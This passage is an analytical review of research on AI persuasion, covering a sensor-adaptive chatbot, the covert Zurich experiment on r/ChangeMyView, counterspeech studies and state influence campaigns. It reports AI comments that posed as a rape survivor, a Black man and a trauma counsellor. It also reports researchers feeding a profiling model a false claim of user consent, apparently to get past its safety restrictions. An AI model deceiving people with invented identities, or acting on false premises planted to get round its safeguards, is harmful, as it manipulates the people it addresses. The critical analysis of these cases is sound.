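The small experiment by Wei and colleagues is unusual because the chatbot was meant to adapt its manner. One version received signals from heart-rate and pupil sensors and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Before people knew about the sensors, they rated this version 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the version without signals. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further with the signals than without them, on a seven-point scale.

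The chatbot's manner did change. It asked a question in 68% of its replies when it had the signals and 92% when it didn't. But the researchers removed the signals and the instructions about tone together, so the benefit might have come from telling the model to think about tone, or just from fewer questions. The heart rate may have added nothing, which could be tested by giving the chatbot another participant's heart rate with the same instructions. The arguments could also have changed along with the tone.

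### What a test of style alone would need

The earlier idea of rewording one case for the library in each participant's style would isolate style if the claims and the length stayed the same. Two versions might read:

- Tom's style: "opening til 9 costs 40 quid a week. 60 people came on the trial night. worth it i reckon"
- Nadia's style: "Opening until nine costs £40 a week, and 60 people came on the trial night! I think that's worthwhile!"

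Both versions have 19 words, the same two facts and the same conclusion. The researchers should keep the length of the whole message constant but let sentence length vary, because it is part of the style. They could check the claims with the method from the *Science* paper, in which a model extracts and counts them. The model's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. People who don't know the study's purpose should also check that no version sounds better informed than another.

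Participants would first supply writing samples on other subjects. The researchers would then pair them and randomly assign each pair to receive messages either in their own styles or in each other's. Each style would serve equally often as a match and a mismatch, so if everyone found one person's style clearer, the matched and mismatched averages would rise equally and the effect wouldn't be mistaken for a benefit of matching. A third group would serve as a control. The sender's name would have to stay the same throughout, or the experiment would also be testing impersonation.

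A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of people's final opinions, after allowing for their initial ones. A sample of this size gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 15 points, detecting a five-point benefit takes 144 people per group, and detecting a one-point benefit takes 3,600. Detecting a benefit of 0.43 points, the average for personalisation in the *Science* paper, takes about 19,500. A study with a few hundred participants could therefore rule out a large effect of style, but not one as small as the effect of tailoring.

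Another useful group would receive messages that also copy each person's usual length. A real persuader who mirrors Tom would probably write less, and might have to leave out the cost or the 60 visitors. Comparing this group with the fixed-length one would show whether sounding more like Tom makes up for telling him less.

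## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, without telling the users or the moderators. They wanted to see how well AI persuades people who don't know they are part of an experiment. In the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, every participant had given informed consent.

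Users of the forum award deltas to comments that changed their view. The AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human comments usually do, but this comparison has serious weaknesses. Giving the AI guesses about a user's age or politics made no detectable difference, and AI comments written in the forum's own style did worse than the other AI comments. The researchers decided not to publish their results after the moderators and Reddit objected to the experiment.

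### What the researchers compared

The researchers' only account of the results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract without named authors. It describes three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the models saw only the user's post. For personalised comments, they also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the user's last 100 posts and comments. Community-style comments came from a model fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas.

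The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of the three conditions. None of the conditions copied the individual user's writing style, so the personalised comments are a test of content tailoring, and the last condition is a rough test of community style.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
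| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

### Did knowing about the user help?

The personalised comments came first, but only just. The analysis covered 478 posts, so an even split would give each kind of comment about 159. Before rounding, the rates were 18.0% and 16.8%, which works out at roughly 29 deltas against 27. The margin of error for the difference between two such rates is

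margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts. With these figures, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/159 + 0.168 × 0.832/159), or about 0.083. Personalisation therefore raised the rate by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, give or take 8.3, so it could have done anything from lowering the rate by 7 points to raising it by 9.

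The experiment was far too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. By the previous section's rule of thumb, doing so for a difference of 1.2 points would take about 16,000 posts for each kind of comment. At the researchers' pace of 1,061 posts in four months, collecting that many would take ten years, even if they compared only two kinds of comment and nobody deleted a post.

Press coverage nevertheless tended to credit personalisation. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* presented it as the most persuasive method, and The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) mentioned only the personalised comments when describing how many minds had changed. A reader of either could easily conclude that profiling made the AI persuasive, although the generic comments did about as well.

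One likely reason is that people on this forum explain themselves. Suppose Tom posts "library should shut at 5. i drive past at 7 on my way home and its always empty". From this post alone, a model can suggest that he stop on his way home to pick up a book. A guess that he is a white man in his forties adds little and could be wrong. The abstract doesn't report how often the profiles were right.

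### The weak result for community style

The community-style comments earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones. With 159 posts in each group, the difference is 7.8 percentage points with a margin of error of 7.3, so chance alone is fairly unlikely to explain it. This suggests that sounding like a forum's members doesn't help to persuade them.

But the comments differed in more than style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised comments, while a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote all the community-style ones. In every group, another model chose the best of 16 drafts for each post. The drafts were probably more varied when they came from three models than when they came from one.

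The training data is a bigger problem. A model trained on winning comments learns their length, amount of evidence and type of argument as well as their wording. If forum members usually make one point from experience, a model that imitates them will tend to do the same, while an ordinary GPT-4o might make four points and cite a study. In the large experiments on political opinions, the number of factual claims best predicted how persuasive a chatbot would be, so the fine-tuned model may have done worse because it argued as forum members do, with fewer factual claims.

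A winning comment also succeeds for reasons specific to the post it answers, such as spotting a mistake in a user's sums about rent. Fine-tuning on thousands of these comments may teach a model what successful comments look like without teaching it to find the mistakes in a new post. An older study of the forum by Tan and colleagues gives another reason for caution. It found an apparent link between success and shared function words, but the link reversed when they compared replies of equal length.

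The result is decent evidence that fine-tuning on a forum's successful comments isn't an easy way to persuade its members, but much weaker evidence about whether sounding like a member helps. Rewording half of the generic comments in the forum's style would have tested that better.

### How much better than people?

The researchers put the AI's success rate at three to six times the human rate. They randomised which kind of AI comment a post received, but not whether the comment came from an AI or a person, so this comparison should be interpreted much more cautiously than the others.

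The comparison favoured human commenters in one respect. The human baseline covers only direct replies to the original post, which the forum requires to challenge the user's view, but it counts a delta given anywhere in the discussion that follows. Someone whose first reply failed to persuade could therefore still earn one later in the discussion. The researchers also report that the AI's advantage held after they accounted for how soon after a post each comment appeared.

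Still, the baseline is an average over everyone who replied, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed an archive of the AI comments, each was the best of 16 drafts, and their median length was 226 words. The experiment's second comparison is more informative. The researchers calculated a success rate for each user who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, and counted those who already had at least 30 deltas as experts. The personalised comments did better than 98% of these experts, the generic ones better than 96%, and the community-style ones better than 75%.

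Those percentiles are imprecise, because the personalised comments' true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 25%, and an expert's own rate may be based on a few dozen comments. But the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole advantage to lazy human replies.

#### The missing posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478. They discarded the other 55% because those posts had since been deleted. Random assignment made the three groups comparable at the start, but the comments could then have influenced which posts were deleted.

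Suppose each kind of comment went to 354 posts and earned 30 deltas, all on posts that weren't deleted. If users deleted 195 posts in one group and 150 in the other, the success rates would be 30/159 (19%) and 30/204 (15%), a four-point difference even though the two kinds of comment were equally persuasive. The observed difference between personalised and generic comments was about one point. The abstract doesn't break the deletions down by group, so we can't rule out that uneven deletions produced that difference.

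Deletions could also inflate the AI's lead over people. A user who regrets a post and soon deletes it was probably never going to award a delta. Excluding such posts raises the success rate of whoever replied to the rest, and the abstract doesn't say whether the researchers also excluded them from the human baseline. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments by the AI accounts, a rate of 7.7%, compared with an average of about 15% across the three groups in the analysis. The two rates have different bases, so neither simply corrects the other, but even 7.7% would be almost three times the human rate.

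The AI and human comments also replied to different selections of posts. The researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, since the models might have got the facts wrong, but human commenters could reply to any post. If people replied more often to posts about recent news, and views about the news are harder to change, that alone would lower their success rate.

#### What a delta is worth

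A delta can mean less than a change of mind. In an example in the abstract, a user who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave one delta to a commenter for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored" and another to a commenter who argued that all teachers should earn more. Neither award shows that the user abandoned the original proposal. Nobody followed up with users a month later to see whether any change in their views had lasted.

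This affects claims about how persuasive AI is in absolute terms more than comparisons between kinds of comment, because every comment needed a delta from the same sort of user to count as persuasive. It could still bias those comparisons if people give deltas partly out of courtesy and feel that a long, polite comment deserves one.

#### Bots talking to bots

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, criticise the experiment for not controlling for bots and trolls among the forum's users. They argue that so much of Reddit is now AI-generated that the experiment may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. This is a fair worry about the overall rates, but bots are a poor explanation for the differences between the three kinds of AI comment, because random assignment should have spread any bots about evenly across them.

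The Atlantic notes that the comparison assumes no other commenters used AI to improve their arguments. If some did, and it helped them, unaided humans did even worse than 3%, and the researchers understated the AI's lead over them.

Outsiders can't settle most of these points without the full paper and data. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis, but an extended abstract has room for little beyond the results. The finding that AI comments did well fits the laboratory evidence and is probably right, though the exact multiple deserves little weight.

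### Invented lives

The AI comments could include whatever invented experience suited the argument, an advantage that honest people lack. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder reports that another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* discusses the planned instructions, which ruled out lying about facts but let the models make up a persona.

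That is an odd place to draw the line, because when someone says "I was a surrogate and nobody exploited me", their experience is the evidence. If it never happened, the comment makes a false claim about surrogacy that nobody can look up.

Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label 1,532 of the comments, and it found first-person claims to an identity, such as a profession or an experience, in 42.9% of them. If each group supplied about a third of the archive and the labels are roughly right, personalised comments with such claims could make up at most 33% of the total, so some of the claims must have come from other groups. The Decoder suggests instead that the invented identities belonged to the personalised comments. The archive doesn't record which comment belonged to which group, so nobody can check whether comments with an invented past earned more deltas.

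Under "targeting", they also found references to identity in 46.1% of comments, but this figure overstates how personal the comments were. The examples include a mention of "teenagers" in a discussion of mental health and one of "American tourists" in a discussion of Europe. The conversations were about those groups, and the user may not have belonged to either.

The AI comments cited outside sources and personal experience far more often than human commenters did in earlier studies, and they disagreed more. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the forum's rule that direct replies have to challenge the post. The heavy use of sources and experience is harder to explain, and suggests that the AI comments as a whole didn't argue much like the forum's members, even though one of the three kinds of comment came from a model trained on those members' writing.

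### The case against the experiment

On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators told users about the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They said that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission if asked. They called the experiment psychological manipulation of people who hadn't agreed to it.

The invented identities caused the most anger. A comment that begins "as a Black man" uses the standing of a whole group, even if it doesn't carry a real person's name. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, counts the marginalised groups that the AI misrepresented among those the researchers wronged. The invented identities also misled individual users. Someone who wrote about sexual violence against men received a sympathetic reply from an AI posing as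 a survivor.

The profiling was a separate grievance. Users had made their posts public, but people who mention their job in one thread and their town in another don't expect a stranger to combine these details and use them in an argument. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. Whatever their reason, they knew what consent would have involved. Alpert and Adams think the researchers did this to get around the models' safety restrictions.

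The moderators say that the ethics committee had reviewed a study of arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. According to the abstract, the committee approved the study. If the moderators are right, that approval didn't cover personalisation or fine-tuning, the features that made the study most intrusive and most interesting.

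### The researchers' defence

The researchers' main argument for keeping the experiment secret was realism. People in ordinary experiments are often paid and know that someone may be trying to persuade them, which could make them more suspicious or more obliging than usual. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes comments in which the researchers said that "an unaware setting was necessary" because such studies can't show how people behave when they don't know about the attempt, as they wouldn't with a real manipulator.

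The researchers also argued that the risks were small and the benefits large. They said that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, that a researcher read every comment before it was posted, and that the accounts contributed a tiny share of the forum's daily traffic. In a statement to users carried by Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said that anyone with bad intentions could already do the same thing to swing an election. On this view, it was better to study the technique first.

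The point about realism is a good one. The moderators replied that OpenAI had run a more ethical study using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, but recruited testers judged the arguments in that study. As earlier sections showed, readers' ratings can be a poor guide to whether a text changes anyone's mind. A delta from the person who holds the opinion is better evidence. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could widen a discussion even when openly labelled as AI. Honest experiments with bots in discussions are therefore possible, but this finding is about the range of arguments rather than persuasion.

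The rest of the defence is weaker, partly because it is inconsistent. The researchers argue that the forum was an ethical place for the study because its users ask to hear opposing arguments. But the targets of an election campaign or a scam haven't asked to be persuaded, so relying on the users' willingness makes the results less relevant to real manipulation.

The human review also gives little reason for confidence. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewers also approved what the fake survivor wrote. They either missed the harm in these comments or defined harm narrowly.

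### When researchers can do without consent

Researchers often study online communities without asking anyone. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Many of those studies only read existing posts, but the r/ChangeMyView researchers intervened in the forum. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator gave that as the reason for objecting. The moderator said the forum has helped many research teams, but these researchers didn't ask first and did more than observe.

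Ethics boards sometimes allow deception. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk should be no greater than that of daily life. No other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be worth the intrusion. Afterwards, the researchers have to tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. In a community such as a village or a school, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, and Hurst thinks moderators have that role on a forum.

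The experiment did badly by these standards. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen this. The researchers planned to tell the community and contacted the moderators after they finished. But a general announcement won't reach everyone who received a comment, and people who never learn they were in a study can't withdraw their data.

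Opinions differ on the value of the results. The moderators wrote that the research "demonstrates nothing new", but this is an overstatement, because almost all earlier evidence came from people who knew they were in a study. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with laboratory studies. A more serious objection is that the sample was too small. Part of the case for profiling people without their knowledge was that it would show whether profiling works, but 159 posts per group could have shown that only if the effect was very large.

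The defence fails most clearly in explaining why the researchers didn't ask the moderators for permission. The need for realism may explain why they couldn't warn each user before commenting, but they could still have asked the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The obvious reason they didn't is that they expected the moderators to say no, and that hardly justifies not asking.

As a middle course, the moderators could have invited members to join a study in which some replies over the coming months might come from an AI. The results would have been less realistic, because volunteers would have been a little more alert than usual and might have differed from other users, but they would still have come from people defending their own opinions on their own forum. The researchers could also have barred the AI from inventing identities. Its arguments would have been tested just as realistically,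 though the study would have shown less about what a dishonest persuader can do.

Several academics were harsher than Hurst. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, called the experiment "the worst internet-research ethics violation I have ever seen". Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado compared it unfavourably with Facebook's 2012 study of emotional contagion, in which the company altered the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether this changed their moods. That study affected far more people, but nobody at Facebook read a user's history and then replied while posing as someone who had suffered the same thing.

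The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Getting signed consent from each participant wouldn't have solved this, because members who never received an AI comment also have to wonder whether the next reply they get is from a bot.

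### What happened afterwards

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it, among other things, to oppose publication, apologise publicly and require future researchers to get permission from moderators.

By the time of the university's first response, its ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator and promised to scrutinise future studies more closely, including by coordinating with communities beforehand. But the commission said that it had no power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The moderators rejected this response and made the affair public.

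Within days, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced that the company had banned all the accounts involved, and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

According to the university, its ethics committee considered the project in April 2024 as one of four related studies (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). The committee called this one exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers openly broke those rules. But the committee's advice isn't binding, and the university said that the researchers were responsible for the study. The ethics approval mentioned in the abstract therefore meant much less than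 most readers would have assumed.

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Reddit's systems hid the comments of 21 of them within two weeks, but the other 13 carried on for months. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and they take this as a sign that bots could blend into online communities. The hiding of the 21 accounts' comments suggests that it is easier for bots to blend in with readers than to get past a platform's systems, although Reddit may have reacted to something other than the writing. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had since refined its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

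The backlash also did harm. One of the researchers told a colleague at Zurich that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research worried that companies would use the scandal as an excuse to shut out independent scientists, as it says they did after earlier scandals, while continuing to experiment on users themselves. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he had felt violated, but that the researchers were probably well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

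More than a year later, the researchers are still officially anonymous. In April 2025 the university promised a detailed investigation of the incident and of how it reviews such studies. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the warning and the bans, but report no outcome of that investigation or of Reddit's legal demands. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, so anyone can read what the AI wrote. The archive lacks the labels for the three groups, however, so nobody outside the team can recalculate the success rates.

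## Tailored replies to toxic comments

Some people who object to the Zurich experiment might accept a hidden AI that tried to make online discussions less hostile. It could do this through counterspeech, which means replying to a hateful or toxic comment instead of removing it. A model can write thousands of such replies and adapt each one to the conversation, the forum and the person addressed. In the main study of this idea, readers rated a few adapted replies slightly higher than generic ones, but the researchers never sent any to the commenters. In an experiment that did send replies to hateful users, a fixed warning did better than one a model had written for the occasion.

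### What the model knew about the user

In *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2025, first released in December 2024), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reply to 128 comments from five Reddit forums about American politics. A program had scored each comment as toxic, meaning likely to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers prompted the model to act as a moderator who had come across hate speech and to reply briefly and respectfully.

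The researchers combined several kinds of extra information and training into 36 versions.

| Addition | What it could convey |
|---|---|
| Up to two earlier messages from the thread | Mainly content |
| Ten earlier comments by the user | Style and content |
| A summary of twenty of the user's comments | Style and interests |
| Fine-tuning on about 7,500 Reddit comments with replies | Community style and typical content |
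| Fine-tuning on one or two collections of counterspeech | How others answer hate |

The prompt that included the ten comments instructed the model to use them to "understand the user's style and personalize your response". The prompt for the summary ruled out guessing age, gender or other personal details, whereas the Zurich researchers had deliberately inferred such details.

Cima and colleagues then chose seven versions and took 20 typical replies from each. They paid 4,797 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to rate some of these replies from 1 to 5. The raters judged, among other things, whether the reply was suitable as counterspeech, whether it would persuade the comment's author to rejoin the conversation civilly, and whether an AI had written it. About half of the raters also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user.

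### Which adaptations helped

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same ratings, so the two papers report one experiment. The later paper adds an analysis of what went wrong, in which a program checked every reply for signs of moderation, such as a direct request or an appeal to shared norms.

| Version | Ratings compared with the plain model | Replies with no sign of moderation | Toxic replies |
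|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, sees only the comment | – | 0% | 0% |
| Plain model, with the thread | Similar or better | 0% | 0% |
| Plain model, with the thread and user's comments | Similar or better | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit | Worse | 80% | 13% |
| Trained on Reddit counterspeech, with user's comments | Worse | 36% | 5% |
| Trained on both counterspeech collections, with user's comments | Worse | 66% | 3% |
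| Trained on counterspeech and Reddit, with the thread and user's comments | Worse | 91% | 9% |

Putting context in the prompt helped a little, while fine-tuning made the replies worse. The third and last versions in the table were given the same information, so the extra information can't explain why the last one failed. One of the counterspeech collections consists of arguments against hateful claims that never address the person making them, and the model learned to do the same. It learned to chat from the Reddit data. When a user joked crudely about a political slogan, a fine-tuned version answered, "I think it's more about the color than anything else." That would be a normal reply from another member, but it does nothing to calm a discussion.

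The Reddit data was also often hostile, with 19% of its comment–reply pairs above the toxicity threshold. Training on it made the model's style more like that of the toxic comments. Raters generally found the fine-tuned replies more human but less suitable and less persuasive. On r/ChangeMyView, too, the least persuasive AI was the one trained on the forum's own comments.

The study provides little evidence about mirroring the user's style. The plain model's replies scored 0.519 for grammatical similarity to the user's writing, and adding the thread and the user's comments raised this only to 0.535. This version began its reply to someone who had written an angry line about the Christian god with "Hi there! I understand that you may have strong feelings about religion". Nobody rated replies from the plain model when it had the user's comments but not the thread, or from any version that used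 the summary.

### How large the differences were

Among raters who saw only the comment and the reply, the version given the thread and the user's comments did significantly better than the plain model on suitability and on persuading the author. Among raters who also saw the context, the version given only the thread did significantly better at persuading the author, but most other improvements weren't significant. These results don't consistently support using someone's comment history.

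The papers plot these differences without giving numbers, but they were probably tiny. Agreement between raters averaged 0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roughly, this means that 0.4% of the variation in ratings depended on which reply people were reading. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the replies' average ratings would have a standard deviation of about √0.004, or 0.06, points. With over 2,000 raters in each group, even such small differences can be statistically significant.

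Cima and colleagues suggest that people disagreed because they want different things from counterspeech, which would be a reason to personalise it. Some raters may also have paid little attention because they earned only 70 cents, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed the control questions.

The automatic scores didn't match human judgements. The researchers had used these scores to pick the best and worst versions in three categories, and the two versions that people liked most were both among the "worst". On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the automatic ranking scored −0.05 against the raters without context and −0.43 against those with it. Seven versions are too few to show that automatic scores generally reverse people's rankings, but they clearly can't replace people here. One reason is that the score for adaptation measured only how far a reply's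 wording differed from the plain model's, so an irrelevant reply could score well.

The human ratings are limited in a more basic way, because they are third parties' guesses about how a stranger would react and aren't evidence that any toxic user changed.

### Adapting the tone

Suppose people on Nadia's neighbourhood forum are joking about the library's opening hours, and Rob writes "9pm?? only an idiot needs a library at 9pm". A model could reply in either of these ways:

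- Generic: "Hi there! I understand that you feel strongly about the opening hours, but please don't call people idiots. What closing time would you prefer?"
- Adapted to the thread's tone: "ha, strong views on library hours! maybe leave out the idiots though rob. when would you shut it?"

Both replies acknowledge Rob's feelings, object to the insult and ask the same question. The first sounds like a moderator and the second like a neighbour. I expect Rob would find the second less annoying, but it could make the objection easier to dismiss as a joke. If the model had read further up the thread, it could add that Nadia works until eight, but that would adapt the content rather than the style.

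The phrase "I understand" is typical of language models. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models argue against real posts from r/ChangeMyView, then used classifiers to look for nine social signals in the AI replies and in human comments. Nearly all the AI replies contained the signal they call trust, often in phrases like the one in the title. Trust was among the rarest signals in human comments that had earned a delta, which users award when a comment changes their view. Those comments shared knowledge and stressed similarity more often than other human comments or the AI replies did.

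Dönmez and Falenska also showed people 100 posts, each with a human comment that had changed the poster's view and a GPT-3.5 reply that the poster had never seen. In 83% of cases, most raters thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. The AI replies might have worked too, but the result shows how much an understanding tone can impress onlookers, whether or not it persuades the person addressed.

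A friendly tone may not be necessary. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter. Plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate and toxicity, and sarcasm sometimes helped. These were natural conversations, so people may have chosen a plain style in discussions that were already calming down. The researchers used matching to reduce this problem.

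### What happened when hateful users got a reply

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, measured behaviour instead of impressions. Their analysis covers 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X (formerly Twitter). They randomly assigned these people to get no reply, one of a few fixed messages by human experts, or a message that Llama 3 had written about their particular post. Each message either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could have consequences for the person's own life. The model wasn't given the user's other posts, so the study tested tailoring a reply's content to a single post.

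| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| AI, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The fixed warning reduced hateful posts by about one per person after adjusting for users' earlier behaviour (p = 0.02). People who got the AI's warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the fixed one (p = 0.03). People who got the AI's appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their post than those who got no reply (p = 0.03).

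I think this is good evidence that the AI replies had no large benefit, but weak evidence that they backfired. Four of the 18 main comparisons were significant, when we would expect about one by chance, and all four had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05.

Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the AI and felt deceived. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a finding of the experiment, but nobody asked the users what they thought. In addition, people wrote the fixed messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of having a machine write the reply.

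The kind of appeal a reply makes may matter more than how closely it fits the person's post. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested four strategies on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets and found that asking them to take a minority's perspective reduced hate speech.

### Does a good aim make it acceptable?

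Reducing hatred online is a good aim, but it doesn't settle whether someone may read a user's history and have a machine reply while it poses as a person, when the user has agreed to neither. Cima and colleagues collected each user's comments from across Reddit, so a comment in a support group could shape a reply in a political forum. A government that regarded its critics as toxic could use the same method on them.

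Even a system built with good intentions has to select which comments to answer, and it will make mistakes. One of the 128 "toxic" comments was "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha", which looks like part of a friendly exchange. The model wrote a reply asking the commenter to stop insulting the residents of Saskatchewan. Cima and colleagues' first paper lists this reply among its examples of effective counterspeech.

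Supporters of such systems can reasonably reply that the usual alternatives, deleting posts and banning users, restrict speech far more than an unwelcome answer does. Volunteers can't keep up, and they risk exhaustion and retaliation. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only a quarter of Germans who had seen hate speech online had intervened. Someone being abused may also care much more about whether the abuse stops than about whether the abuser knows who wrote the reply.

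On privacy, Cima and colleagues point out that they used only public comments and looked for topics and style, not sensitive traits. For real-world use, they recommend disclosing the AI, having people review its replies, limiting profiling and letting users opt out.

Bär and colleagues go further and argue that their users had given informed consent, because X's terms of service say that people may receive replies from others. Staff checked every message before sending it, and the researchers told users about the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. But accepting replies from other users doesn't amount to consent to take part in an experiment, or to receive machine-written replies from accounts disguised as ordinary users. The researchers had given the accounts ordinary names and posted remarks about sunsets from them so that they would look natural.

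The case for answering hate on a large scale is strong, and it doesn't depend on profiling users or hiding that AI wrote the replies. The fixed warning needed no information about the user, and it was the only reply that significantly reduced hateful posts. A model can also read the thread, as any participant would, without looking through someone's history. Disclosing that AI wrote a reply may well make it less effective, since people rate AI messages as less empathetic. But a reply that works only if the reader believes a person cared enough to write it depends on deceiving them.

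Obermaier and colleagues recommend that AI should support people who answer hate instead of replacing them, with humans providing the empathy and solidarity. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024), people hesitate to post replies written entirely by AI because they lose their personal voice. Style personalisation could help them keep it. Nadia could have a model draft a reply to Rob in her own style, correct it and post it under her own name, without anyone studying Rob's old comments. Obermaier and colleagues do not say how much help from a model would make a label necessary.

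## Covert influence campaigns and the European rules on manipulation and disclosure

Governments and the companies they hire already use language models to write posts under false identities. In the best-documented recent cases, the campaigns don't seem to have copied a particular person's style, and most of the posts attracted little attention. They still raise ethical problems that style personalisation could make worse. The European Union now requires people to disclose their use of AI in many situations, but its rules don't cover much of the AI-written text that people post by hand.

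### What investigators have found

Much of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask ChatGPT to write. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned, both probably run from China.

One group wrote short comments in English that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Its members posed as Americans and posted the comments on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The other group ordered comments in bulk, with a character limit and a colloquial tone, on subjects such as American tariffs. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform together.

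A Russian campaign tried harder to look respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces it to accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed body of experts with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote posts for five platforms and replies to real Substack users. The replies usually asked those users to follow the institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

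These operators cared about style, but not about any one person's. A colloquial tone is at most a crude form of community style. The Russian operators mainly wanted ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to where they came from. Their website, which they had filled without ChatGPT's help, contained such clues. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. ChatGPT's generic English is a weakness when it imitates Tom, but it is useful to people whose own English would reveal where they came from.

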